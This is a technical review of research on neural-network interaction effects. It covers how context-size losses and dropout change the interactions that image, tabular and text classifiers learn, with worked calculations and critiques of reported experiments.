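Training adds either loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary classification loss. The losses control interaction strength more precisely than the formula suggests. When Deng and colleagues trained AlexNets on Tiny ImageNet with several choices of r₁ and r₂, interaction strength mostly rose or fell within the intended range. Larger weights gave larger shifts, and combining two losses that encourage interactions could produce an interaction-strength curve with two peaks. Training took two to three times as long.

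The loss that encourages interactions can also produce networks with strong interactions at middle context sizes. On the image datasets, these networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce weak interactions at these sizes, even though networks can represent strong ones.

### Fitting and generalisation

Deng and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with small-, middle- and large-context networks. For small-context networks, they suppressed interactions with r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1. For large-context networks, they suppressed interactions with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.5. For middle-context networks, they used a loss that encouraged interactions, with r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7.

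The table combines the losses they reported in 2025 with the test accuracies Deng and colleagues reported in 2021 for the same kinds of network. The losses and accuracies may come from different training runs.

| Data and architecture | Training | Training loss | Loss gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Small-context | 0.093 | 0.384 | 86.97% |
| | Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.580 | 88.52% |
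| | Large-context | 0.004 | 0.761 | 88.68% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Small-context | 0.059 | 0.396 | 89.99% |
| | Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.507 | 90.50% |
| | Large-context | 0.002 | 0.614 | 90.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | Small-context | 0.188 | 1.66 | 58.68% |
| | Ordinary | 0.016 | 2.76 | 56.00% |
| | Large-context | 0.027 | 2.88 | 56.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | Small-context | 0.226 | 1.75 | 55.60% |
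| | Ordinary | 0.006 | 2.98 | 56.16% |
| | Large-context | 0.011 | 3.35 | 55.36% |

Small-context networks fitted their training data less closely and had the smallest loss gap in all four comparisons. Large-context networks had the largest gap. Deng and colleagues conclude that large contexts also improve fitting, but in the image experiments the large-context networks had the same training loss as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and a slightly higher one on Tiny ImageNet. The small- and large-context networks differed more on the television data. There, the large-context network reached almost 100% training accuracy while its validation loss climbed steeply, and the small-context network's training and validation curves nearly overlapped.

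On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy was highest in the networks with the largest gaps and lowest in those with the smallest. On Tiny ImageNet, the small-context AlexNet was 2.7 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but the small-context VGG-16 was 0.6 points less accurate. Averaged over both datasets and three architectures, including VGG-19, accuracy was 72.7% for small-context networks, 72.4% for ordinary ones, 72.5% for large-context ones and 71.7% for middle-context ones.

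Many of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. The 2021 study used 50 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 categories. With the usual 50 validation images per category, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.3 points, as large as the large-context networks' advantage over ordinary ones.

### A smaller loss gap without better accuracy

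The small-context networks had the lowest test loss (the training loss plus the loss gap) in all four comparisons. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, it was 1.98, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary network and 3.36 for the large-context one. The small-context networks' smaller loss gap therefore wasn't just the result of doing worse on the training data. However, they classified about the same number of images correctly as the others.

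Deng and colleagues attribute the similar accuracies to two effects that roughly cancel. In their account, large contexts help fitting but harm generalisation, while small contexts do the opposite. A simpler explanation would be that the networks differ in confidence, which changes the loss but not the number of errors.

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training image and 90% of test images correctly, with log odds of 5 in favour of whichever class it chooses. Its training loss is 0.007, its test loss is 0.507 and the gap between them is 0.50. Halving all its log odds raises the training loss to 0.079, lowers the test loss to 0.329 and shrinks the gap to 0.25, without changing any predictions. The small-context networks differ from ordinary ones in the same way, with higher training loss, lower test loss, a smaller gap and similar accuracy.

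Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful in itself, for example when people act on a network's probabilities. But rescaling an ordinary network's outputs after training can achieve much of this without changing its interactions. A fairer comparison would rescale each network's outputs to minimise its loss on held-out images, then compare test losses. Comparing the gaps between training and test accuracy would also help, since rescaling does not affect them.

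### Robustness to adversarial changes

Large-context interactions may also make networks easier to mislead. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared interactions in ordinary images with those in images altered to fool a classifier. The alterations mainly changed interactions in large contexts and left those in small contexts almost intact.

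Deng and colleagues tested the altered networks under attack, using census and television data. The attack changes all input variables step by step in the direction that raises the network's loss, while keeping each variable within a set distance of its original value. The table gives the percentage of examples that each five-layer and eight-layer network still classified correctly under attack.

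| Training | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Television, 5 layers | Television, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-context | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Ordinary | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-context | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| Large-context | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

The differences are much larger than those in test accuracy, at least on the census data, and the ranking is the same in all four columns. The results support a link between large contexts and fragility, but not a simple one, because ordinary networks have strong interactions in large contexts yet withstood the attack better than middle-context networks did. Deng and colleagues place these two types together between the extremes, which hides a difference of more than 20 points on the census data.

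These networks were also trained differently from the ones in the image comparison. In the 2021 paper, which includes the same figures, Deng and colleagues explain that the small- and large-context networks were trained with both a suppressing loss and an encouraging one. The added losses had ten times as much weight in the small- and middle-context networks as in the large-context ones, so some of the variation in robustness may come from that difference in weight.

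Robustness depends on training method as well as context size. Ren and colleagues found that adversarial training, which includes misleading inputs in the training data, makes large-context interactions much harder to disturb.

### What else the losses change

Besides moving interactions from one context size to another, the suppressing loss for small-context image networks also favours less confident predictions on intact images. It compares the intact image with a version that has 30% of its patches masked, and is lowest when the masked version's scores are exactly 70% of the intact version's, apart from a constant shared by all classes. Deviations from this ratio add less to the loss when all the scores are smaller. The loss for large-context networks never uses the intact image. This difference alone could explain why only the small-context networks had a clearly higher training loss.

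Training the large-context networks also changes the effects of single variables. These effects cancel in Δu when r₁ is above zero, but the large-context networks used r₁ = 0. The 2021 paper defines the signal in that case as the average score with half the patches visible minus the score with everything masked. Suppressing this signal discourages the network from using both single patches and interactions in small contexts.

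In effect, large-context networks learn to give uncertain predictions when half the image is missing, which makes another of the experiments harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues masked test images either at random or only around the edges. Large-context networks did much worse with random masking, and the researchers took this as evidence that these networks represent the overall structure of objects. But the training had directly penalised confident predictions on randomly masked images, so poor performance on them is to be expected.

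Two more comparisons would help to separate these influences. The first is with networks trained on equally many masked images with their ordinary labels, which would show the effect of masking alone. The second is with networks penalised for confidence on intact images until their training loss matches that of the small-context networks. If either kind of network had the same small loss gap, context size would not be needed to explain the gap.

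The experiments also leave open whether large groups of variables cause over-fitting, because a network that favors small contexts can still have large-group effects. In the game f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃, variables 1 and 2 have an interaction of 1 when variable 3 is masked and 0 when it is present. This is a small-context interaction, but it depends on a third-order group effect that cancels the pair's effect. Since a pair effect alone is equally strong in every context, suppressing large-context interactions could make a network's group effects more complex. Calculating the group effects of the altered networks would show whether this happened.

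## The mathematics of how dropout weakens interactions

A group effect adds to the score only when every variable in its group is present. If dropout keeps each variable independently with probability 1−p, it keeps all k variables in a group with probability (1−p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, this probability is 1/2 for a single variable, 1/4 for a pair and 1/16 for a group of four.

Zhang and colleagues apply this survival probability to the interaction between two units in a context, and Lengerich and colleagues apply it to the pure interactions of functional ANOVA. Both mainly derive how random masks affect a fixed function. Training with dropout changes the function, and the effect of that change needs a separate argument.

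### How group effects survive masking

At p = 0.5, the average score of the example game f = 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃x₄ over all random masks is 0.75. Of the 16 equally likely masks, one keeps all four variables and gives a score of 6. Three keep variables 1 and 2 with at most one other variable, and give a score of 2 each. The remaining 12 give 0, so the average is 12/16 = 0.75. Multiplying each effect by its survival probability gives the same total, since the pair's effect shrinks from 2 to 0.5 and the four-variable effect shrinks from 4 to 0.25.

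Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, prove that averaging any function over random masks multiplies the Harsanyi dividend of every group of k variables by (1−p)ᵏ. The score is a sum of dividends, and a group's dividend stays in the sum only if the whole group survives masking, which happens with probability (1−p)ᵏ. Because a function has only one set of dividends, the shrunken values must be the dividends of the averaged function.

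This theorem holds for any network, whatever the signs of its effects. Jin and colleagues use it to study explanations rather than dropout. They average a classifier's predictions over masked copies of an input so that revealing a few more features changes the prediction less often.

Jin and colleagues also show that masking affects Fourier terms differently, by moving their weight to smaller groups of variables. At p = 0.5, a four-variable term with a coefficient of 1 turns into 16 terms, one for each subset of the variables, each with a coefficient of 1/16. Masking therefore weakens the four-variable term and creates new lower-order terms.

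An OR effect among k variables disappears only when dropout removes all of them, so it survives with probability 1 − pᵏ, where p is the dropout rate. For four redundant variables at p = 0.5, this is 94%, compared with 50% for a single variable. A network that can recognise sky from any one of ten blue patches therefore loses almost nothing under dropout. Dividends give the same result because their signs alternate. At p = 0.5, two redundant variables with a joint OR effect of 1 have dividends of 1, 1 and −1, which shrink to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25 and add up to 0.75. Dropout thus weakens effects that need every variable in a group more than effects that any one of them can produce.

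### Pairwise interactions in a thinned context

Zhang and colleagues consider the interaction between two units, i and j, in a context of m other units. This interaction is the sum over q of C(m,q) × J_q(i,j), where J_q(i,j) is the average dividend of groups that contain i, j and q context units.

1. Dropout removes some of the context units and leaves r of them. The number r varies from mask to mask, with an average of (1−p)m.
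2. The interaction in the thinned context is the same sum with r in place of m. It includes no group that needs more than r context units.
3. The part of the interaction that comes from groups with q context units shrinks by the factor C(r,q)/C(m,q).
4. This factor is never above 1, and it falls as q grows, because each step from q to q + 1 multiplies it by (r − q)/(m − q).

For example, if 5 of 10 context units remain, the factor is 0.5 for q = 1, 0.22 for q = 2 and 0.08 for q = 3. Groups that need more than five context units contribute nothing. Averaged over all values of r at p = 0.5, the factors are exactly (1−p)^q, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, dropout is more likely to break up the pattern of pixels that forms a whole eye than the smaller pattern that forms the pupil.

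The exponent is q and not q + 2 because the argument assumes that i and j are always present. An effect that needs only i and j has q = 0 and does not shrink, so by this argument dropout does not weaken interactions in a network whose units interact only in pairs. In the example game, the interaction of variables 1 and 2 in the full context is 6, and dropping half the context on average reduces it to 2 + 4/4 = 3. If dropout can also remove variables 1 and 2, the average is a quarter of that, or 0.75.

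### The same-sign assumption

Even if every part of the interaction shrinks, the total need not. To conclude that dropout weakens the whole interaction, Zhang and colleagues assume that most of the parts have the same sign. Suppose the two effects in the game are 2 and −2:

f = 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃x₄.

In the full context, the interaction of variables 1 and 2 is 0 because a positive and a negative effect cancel. When dropout removes half the context on average, the variables needed for the negative effect are all present only a quarter of the time, so the average interaction rises to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The Shapley interaction index also rises, from 1.33 to 1.83.

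Redundancy can have the same result. If any one of three patches is enough to identify an object, two of them do not interact while the third is visible, because the third is enough on its own. If dropout removes the third patch half the time, the average interaction of the other two is −0.5.

Mixed signs seem to be common in real networks, since positive and negative effects largely cancelled in the August 2026 preprint by Zhang, Ren and Lou. This result doesn't directly test the assumption, which concerns the averages J_q for each pair, but it gives a reason to doubt that the parts usually agree in sign. The theorem about dividends is safer to rely on because it describes each group separately.

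### Masking a fixed share of the inputs

In their study of adversarial robustness, Ren and colleagues make a related argument about masking that leaves exactly t of n inputs visible. They average the score over all such masks and compare how much each context size contributes. Masking lowers the weight of context size m from (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)) to (t − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)) when m is at most t − 2, and to zero when m is larger.

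When dropout leaves 128 of 256 patches, interactions in an empty context keep 50% of their weight, those at context size 100 keep 17%, and those at size 127 or more keep none. Ren and colleagues conclude that dropout removes interactions in large contexts and only slightly affects those in small ones. The effect on small contexts is slight at low dropout rates, but here even interactions in the smallest contexts lose half their weight. Interactions in large contexts lose a greater proportion of their weight than those in small ones, but not a greater absolute amount. Every context size up to t − 2 loses the same amount, and larger sizes lose less because they had less to begin with.

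### Dropout at a rate of one half and the Banzhaf index

Zhang and colleagues also connect dropout to the Banzhaf value. For any unit in a layer of n units, the probability that dropout at p = 0.5 leaves exactly the set S among the others is

0.5^|S| × 0.5^(n − 1 − |S|) = 0.5^(n−1).

This is the same for every S and equals the weight that the Banzhaf value gives each context. They infer that patterns common in the Banzhaf calculation are also common in training, so the network learns them reliably and produces few outlying values for them. In this sense, they call dropout a "smooth factor" for the Banzhaf value and the Banzhaf interaction index.

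Removing each context variable with probability 0.5 and averaging Δf gives the Banzhaf index. This is why the thinned context in the example game gave 3 for variables 1 and 2, the same value as their Banzhaf index. The average differs at other dropout rates, and at p = 0.1 it is 5.24.

However, sampling contexts with equal probability during training does not determine how strong the interactions in them are. A network could learn a large Banzhaf interaction just as reliably as a small one. Training also uses only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, since a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰.

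Rescaling further weakens the match between dropout and the Banzhaf calculation. In training at p = 0.5, dropout doubles the surviving activations, whereas the Banzhaf calculation leaves them unchanged. The next layer therefore receives different inputs even when the same units are present.

### Pure interactions and the remainder term

Lengerich and colleagues start from the functional ANOVA of a function F, with a component f_u for each group of inputs u. They replace dropped inputs with zero and average over the mask M. Their theorem states that

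E[F(X ⊙ M) | X] = Σ [ (1−p)^|u| f_u(X_u) + a_u(X_u) ],

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its own 0 or 1. The first term is again the survival probability times the effect. The remainder a_u covers the masks that remove at least one member of the group:

a_u(X_u) = Σ p^|v| (1−p)^(|u| − |v|) × f_u(X_u with the inputs in v set to 0),

where the sum runs over every non-empty subset v of u. The paper prints the two exponents the other way round, which makes no difference at p = 0.5 but gives the wrong weights at other rates.

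The remainder is zero if the component is a product of factors that are each zero when their input is zero. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, x₁x₂ shrinks to exactly (1−p)² of its original size. Lengerich and colleagues illustrate this with products of one to four inputs. They write that 12.5% of a four-way product remains at p = 0.5, but the formula gives 6.25% for four inputs and 12.5% for three.

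For independent pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the remainder matters. The pure interaction in x₁x₂ is then (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), and averaging it over masks at p = 0.5 gives

0.25(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.125(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.125(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.0625.

The interaction has shrunk to a quarter of its size, as expected, but two single-variable effects have appeared, each with three times the variance of the remaining interaction. As with the Fourier terms, masking moves part of an interaction to smaller groups of variables. In this example, using the mean of 0.5 as the baseline instead of zero would remove the single-variable effects.

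The constant 0.0625 contradicts the proof's claim that the remainder always averages zero over the data. With independent inputs, the claim holds for masks that leave at least one member of the group visible. When dropout removes the whole group, the component takes its value at the all-zero input, which need not be zero. This shifts the output by a constant and does not affect the shrinkage of interactions, but the same claim reappears in the results about training.

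### Slower learning of large effects

Lengerich and colleagues extend the theorem to training by applying it to the gradient, which determines how each example changes the weights. They treat the gradient as a function of the inputs and use functional ANOVA to split it into components. Dropout multiplies each component that depends on k inputs by (1−p)ᵏ and adds a remainder, so they call (1−p)ᵏ the effective learning rate of a k-variable interaction. The same result holds for hidden units when dropout acts on a hidden layer.

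Suppose a network with a single weight w outputs w times the product of k inputs, and the correct answer is the product itself. Without rescaling, masking any input makes the output zero whatever w is, so only the share (1−p)ᵏ of examples with no masked inputs can correct w. With four inputs and p = 0.5, learning is 16 times slower, but w still ends at its correct value of 1. Slower learning therefore weakens an interaction only if training stops before the network has finished learning it.

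In larger networks, the number of inputs in a gradient component can differ from the order of the effect being learned. For example, a network with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no interactions, but for squared loss its gradient for w₁ is proportional to (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)x₁, where y is the correct answer. This contains the product x₁x₂, so dropout shrinks part of the correction to a single-variable effect as if it were a two-variable interaction. The rule that a network learns an effect of order k at a rate of (1−p)ᵏ is therefore an approximation.

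Lengerich and colleagues compare this decline with the growing number of possible interactions, which is C(N,k) for groups of k among N inputs. They argue that the two rates effectively cancel, so a network trained with dropout can still learn high-order interactions but starts with simpler functions. The table shows the calculation for 25 inputs at p = 0.5.

| Order k | Possible groups | Learning rate (1−p)ᵏ | Product |
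|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 4 | 12,650 | 0.0625 | 791 |
| 8 | 1,081,575 | 0.0039 | 4,225 |
| 12 | 5,200,300 | 0.00024 | 1,270 |

The cancellation is only partial, because the product keeps rising up to order 8, while the number of groups alone peaks at orders 12 and 13. The product would fall from the first order onwards only if the dropout rate exceeded 0.92. In a hidden layer of 1,000 units at p = 0.5, the product would peak at order 333.

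This product may also not be the right quantity to balance. If every possible effect grew in proportion to its learning rate, its variance would be proportional to the square of that rate, and the total variance for 25 inputs would peak at order 5. The calculation supports a shift towards simpler functions, but the size of the shift depends on how strongly the data favour each effect.

### How rescaling turns shrinkage into noise

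The theorems above leave surviving variables at their original values, but dropout as normally used divides them by 1−p. For a product of k variables, this exactly offsets the average shrinkage. The product is non-zero with probability (1−p)ᵏ, and is then 1/(1−p)ᵏ times its original size, so its mean is unchanged. Its variance, as a multiple of its original value squared, is

(1−p)ᵏ × [1/(1−p)ᵏ]² − 1 = (1−p)⁻ᵏ − 1.

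At p = 0.5, this is 1 for a single variable, 3 for a pair and 15 for a group of four.

In the example game, rescaling multiplies the pair's term by 4 and the four-variable term by 16 when all the variables in that term remain. The output is 72 if all four variables remain, 8 if variables 1 and 2 remain but at least one of the others is dropped, and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 6, but the variance is 300. The pair's effect contributes 12 of this, the four-variable effect 240, and the covariance between them 48. The four-variable effect is twice as large as the pair's effect but produces 20 times as much variance.

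Squared loss penalises this noise, because the average squared error is the squared error of the mean output plus the variance. Consider the single-weight network again, now with rescaling and a correct answer of 1. Its average loss is

(w − 1)² + w² × [(1−p)⁻ᵏ − 1],

which is lowest at w = (1−p)ᵏ. At test time, when dropout is off, the output is therefore 1/2, 1/4 or 1/16 of the correct answer for k = 1, 2 or 4 at p = 0.5. The survival probability has returned, this time as the size of the learned effect. The older version of dropout gives the same output. In that version w reaches 1 in training, but multiplying each of the k inputs by 1−p at test time shrinks the product by (1−p)ᵏ.

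This is an elementary calculation for a single product. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) gives a related result, comparing the dropout penalty with that of weight decay, a method that discourages large weights. The paper considers a family of networks with equal weights and no biases, and applies dropout by doubling the weights and removing each node with probability 1/2. If the desired output grows exponentially with the number of layers, the dropout penalty also grows exponentially, while the weight-decay penalty grows only polynomially. In both results, dropout penalises outputs that depend on a long series of multiplications. However, the paper varies depth and output size together instead of the number of variables in a group, so it does not prove the formula above in general.

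The formula also relies on the effect being a product. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as an AND when its inputs are 0 or 1. With both inputs equal to 1 and rescaled dropout at p = 0.5, it outputs 3 if both survive and 1 if only one does, so one doubled input can produce the response that normally requires two. The mean rises from 1 to 1.25, and the variance is 1.19 instead of the 3 predicted for a product. In a real network, rescaling can therefore change which combinations of units are enough to activate a later unit.

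Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on the predicted probability of the correct class, which penalises noise less evenly than squared loss. In a two-class network, small noise in the log odds adds about half its variance times q(1−q) to the loss, where q is that probability. The variance is thus multiplied by 0.125 at q = 0.5 but only 0.005 at q = 0.99. The loss therefore penalises noisy group effects much less on examples that the network already classifies confidently.

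### Masking a function and training under masks

In the theorem by Lengerich and colleagues, masking the inputs also changes the target. The target becomes F(X ⊙ M), the value of the true function F after the mask M sets some of the inputs X to zero. In actual training, the target stays the same. A picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" even when dropout removes half of it, so the network learns to predict the original label from the remaining pixels.

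This affects their claim that input dropout biases a network's predictions and that neither more training nor more data can remove the bias. Under squared loss, the best prediction for a masked input is the average target of all examples that look the same after masking. For a complete input, this average is F(X). Without rescaling, a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data could therefore learn to predict F(X) without bias for complete inputs, while learning separate answers for incomplete ones.

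To do this, the network must distinguish a masked input from a real value of zero. That is easy with continuous inputs, which are almost never exactly zero, but harder with black pixels. The network also needs enough complete examples. With 25 inputs, dropout leaves all of them intact in 7% of examples at p = 0.1, but in only one of about 34 million at p = 0.5. At high dropout rates, the network therefore has to generalize from incomplete inputs to complete ones. This is easier if the true function is a sum of effects that each involve a small group of inputs, because the network can then learn each effect from examples in which that group is complete, even if other inputs are masked.

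Rescaling can reintroduce the bias even in a perfectly flexible network. At p = 0.5, a training input with nothing dropped arrives with all its values doubled. To predict x₁x₂, the network must multiply the doubled values and divide by 4. At test time it receives the original values and still divides by 4, so it outputs a quarter of the correct answer. For a product of k inputs, it outputs a fraction (1−p)ᵏ of the correct answer, as before. The conclusion of Lengerich and colleagues can therefore hold under ordinary dropout, but the cause is the rescaling, which their theorem does not include.

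Their theorem, like that of Jin and colleagues, applies more directly when a trained network keeps dropout on during prediction. Some methods do this to estimate the network's uncertainty from how much its masked predictions vary. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy fell more gradually under such masking in two transformers than in ResNets, and suggested that this was probably because the transformers were trained with random masking. The architectures also differed, so we cannot separate the effect of training from that of architecture in this comparison.

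The argument by Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation. They hold a network's dividends fixed while dropout removes part of the context, but training can change the dividends. A network can respond to dropout by relying less on a combination, or by storing the same combination more redundantly.

Suppose a network multiplies two features, each represented by one hidden unit. If we replace each unit with ten identical copies and multiply the averages of the two sets, the output without dropout is the same, but the interaction between any two units from different sets is a hundredth as strong. With rescaled dropout at p = 0.5, the relative variance of the output falls from 3 to 0.21. For a product of four features, it falls from 15 to 0.46. Dropout in a hidden layer can therefore favour much weaker interactions between individual units even when the network computes the same function of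 its inputs.

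## Measured effects of dropout, weight decay and early stopping on interactions

Masking weakens most interactions in a fixed function, but a network trained with masks can adapt to them, so the overall effect of dropout has to be measured in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues measured interactions between hidden units in image classifiers and a language model. Lengerich and colleagues measured the effects of groups of input variables in smaller networks, mostly on artificial data, and compared dropout with early stopping and weight decay.

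### Interaction strength at different dropout rates

Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-11 on a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, because networks trained on the full set over-fitted too little to be useful. They applied dropout just before the third convolutional layer and measured the interactions between the activations at that point. The table gives interaction strength in units of 10⁻⁷ and test accuracy in per cent.

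| Dropout rate p | AlexNet interactions | AlexNet accuracy | VGG-11 interactions | VGG-11 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.73 | 66.2 | 9.26 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.90 | 67.1 | 9.21 | 61.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.77 | 66.6 | 9.15 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5 | 8.01 | 60.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.24 | 66.1 | 6.17 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.93 | 57.0 | 2.69 | 28.5 |

Interaction strength fell with each increase in the dropout rate in both networks, which is good evidence that dropout weakens the measured interactions. Accuracy did not change as consistently. Raising the rate from 0 to 0.5 reduced AlexNet's interaction strength by 61% and increased its accuracy by 1.3 points. The same change reduced VGG-11's interaction strength by 14% and its accuracy by 1.0 point. At a rate of 0.7, AlexNet had a quarter of the interaction strength it had without dropout, and almost the same accuracy.

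Both networks had their weakest interactions and their worst accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.9. A network that has learned very little has few interactions to measure, so weak interactions can indicate under-fitting. The smaller differences in accuracy are hard to interpret. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and random variation between training runs adds to that.

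Dropout did not reliably improve accuracy in the other networks either. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of network and dataset, including the two above, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5. Accuracy rose in five, fell in five and stayed the same in one, with an average change of −0.3 points. The largest gain (3.4 points, for VGG-16) and the largest loss (5.0 points, for VGG-19) were both on Tiny ImageNet. ResNet-18 lost 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet and 0.6 on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ResNet losses to a known conflict between dropout and batch normalisation, but this cannot explain why ResNet-34 gained 0.4 points.

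They also trained BERT on a tenth of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with dropout after the embedding layers, which turn words into vectors. At a dropout rate of 0.5, interaction strength fell from 36.89 to 24.06 (×10⁻⁵), and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.1%. If they tested on SST-2's usual 872 validation sentences, that gain is seven more sentences classified correctly. An accuracy of 77% is low for BERT, which normally exceeds 90% on this task after pretraining on a large body of text. These networks may have started from random weights, in which case the result is weak evidence about dropout in a pretrained model.

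### What the fall in strength could mean

Dividing by the output range probably does not explain the fall in normalised interactions. Dropout makes the training data harder to fit, which should narrow that range and make the normalised interactions larger. The raw interactions may therefore have fallen by more than the table shows.

Redundancy is a more serious alternative explanation, because copying hidden units weakens the interactions between them without changing the function the network computes. Two copies of each unit would cut an interaction by 75%, so modest duplication could explain AlexNet's 61% fall. Measuring interactions between image patches in the same networks would show whether dropout had also changed how these networks combine parts of the image.

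In Zhang and colleagues' VGG-11 and VGG-19 networks, dropout reduced the small-context interactions that made up most of the total strength. This result neither confirms nor refutes their mathematical argument that dropout weakens the largest groups most, because even their smallest band includes contexts of up to a fifth of the units. In a layer of 10,000 units, that means up to 2,000 other units, enough for very large groups to contribute. Testing the prediction would require measuring the effects of groups by size.

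### Measuring effects with decision trees

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) fit decision trees to a network's outputs in *On Dropout, Overfitting, and Interaction Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their study. They call this distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate another. They use XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees are fitted in stages, each one level deeper than the last and fitted to what the shallower trees leave unexplained. A tree with k levels of splits can test at most k variables on the way to any prediction, so each stage adds effects of one order higher. The variance of a stage's predictions measures the size of the effects at that order.

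How such programs usually build trees may help explain why the method exaggerates high-order effects when it has few samples. They choose one split at a time, taking whichever reduces the error most. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, splitting on x₁ alone does not reduce the error, because the product averages zero on both sides of the split. The program then chooses its first split more or less at random. With 25 inputs, it picks x₁ or x₂ only about 8% of the time, and if it picks another input, a two-level tree cannot capture the product. Enough two-level trees will eventually fit it, but if the program moves on to deeper trees too soon, they fit the remainder, and the method counts that part of the pair's effect as higher-order.

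Comparisons between networks are safer than the absolute figures, since some of this error should affect all of them in a similar way.

### Networks trained on pure noise

To measure over-fitting in the absence of real effects, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 samples in which the target was unrelated to the inputs. They drew each of the 25 inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, and the target independently from a normal distribution. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The researchers applied Input Dropout, Activation Dropout or both, and trained ten networks from different starting weights at each setting.

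As the dropout rate rose, the variance of the networks' predictions fell towards zero. Low-order effects made up a steadily larger share of the remaining variance, so dropout shrank high-order effects the most. This is the most direct evidence that dropout discourages networks from learning accidental combinations of input variables.

In this experiment, the variance of the predictions is also a measure of the harm done by over-fitting. The target has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the prediction F, so the expected squared error on new data is

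E[(Y − F)²] = 1 + E[F²].

Predicting zero every time gives an error of 1, and predictions with mean 0 and variance 0.5 give an error of 1.5. This increase does not depend on the order of the effects, so a spurious single-variable effect adds as much error as a spurious ten-variable effect with the same variance. Shrinking high-order effects helps in proportion to their share of the spurious variance.

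Input Dropout worked just as well with 128 units per hidden layer as with 32, but in the wider network Activation Dropout hardly changed the share of low-order effects until its rate reached 0.5. Lengerich and colleagues had expected Activation Dropout to have a weaker effect in wider layers. Redundancy could explain this, since a wide layer has room for spare copies of its hidden units, while each input enters the network only once.

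Activation Dropout could therefore greatly reduce interactions between hidden units, as in AlexNet, while leaving a wide network almost as able to combine its inputs as before. Practical networks are often far wider than 128 units, so the result for the narrow network may not apply to them.

### The best dropout rate when interactions are real

Suppressing every high-order effect helps when all of them are spurious. If some are real, a high dropout rate should make a network miss them, and the best rate should be lower. Lengerich and colleagues tested this by altering 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of messages that a network sorts into 20 discussion groups. They added k random inputs between 0 and 1, and a 21st class that was correct whenever all k added inputs exceeded 0.5. The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, over five runs.

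| Variables k | p = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 54 | 54 | **57** | 55 | 47 |
| 2 | 39 | 38 | **40** | **40** | 38 | 27 |
| 3 | 39 | **41** | **41** | 40 | 40 | 27 |

In the text, Lengerich and colleagues give the best dropout rates as 0.375 for one variable, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three, a steady decline that matches their prediction. But in their table, two rates tie for best with two variables and again with three. Choosing the higher rate in each tie would give 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. With three variables, accuracy varies by only two points between no dropout and a rate of 0.5, and the standard deviations across runs are one or two points. The table is consistent with the prediction but supports it only weakly.

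Adding variables also makes the 21st class less common. It is the correct answer for half of the messages with one added variable, a quarter with two and an eighth with three. As k grows, accuracy therefore depends more on sorting the remaining messages by their text, which may have a best dropout rate of its own. Reporting accuracy separately for the 21st class would show whether dropout was interfering with the added interaction. Adjusting the 0.5 threshold could keep this class equally common in every version.

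The other test used records from New York City's bike-sharing scheme to predict demand. Demand depends on a combination of hourly, daily and weekly cycles, and an earlier study had found real interactions between two and three variables in these data. The best dropout rate was 0, and networks with high rates made larger errors on new data. Lengerich and colleagues argue that this would be surprising if dropout were a general-purpose defence against over-fitting.

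A best dropout rate near zero would not be very surprising, because the dataset is large. A network with plenty of data has little need for protection against over-fitting, and Lengerich and colleagues recommend low rates, or no dropout, for large datasets, with BikeShare as their example. The result could come from the real interactions, the amount of data or both. Training on progressively smaller samples of the same records would help to separate these explanations. If the best rate stayed near zero even when the networks clearly over-fitted, the interactions would be the more likely reason.

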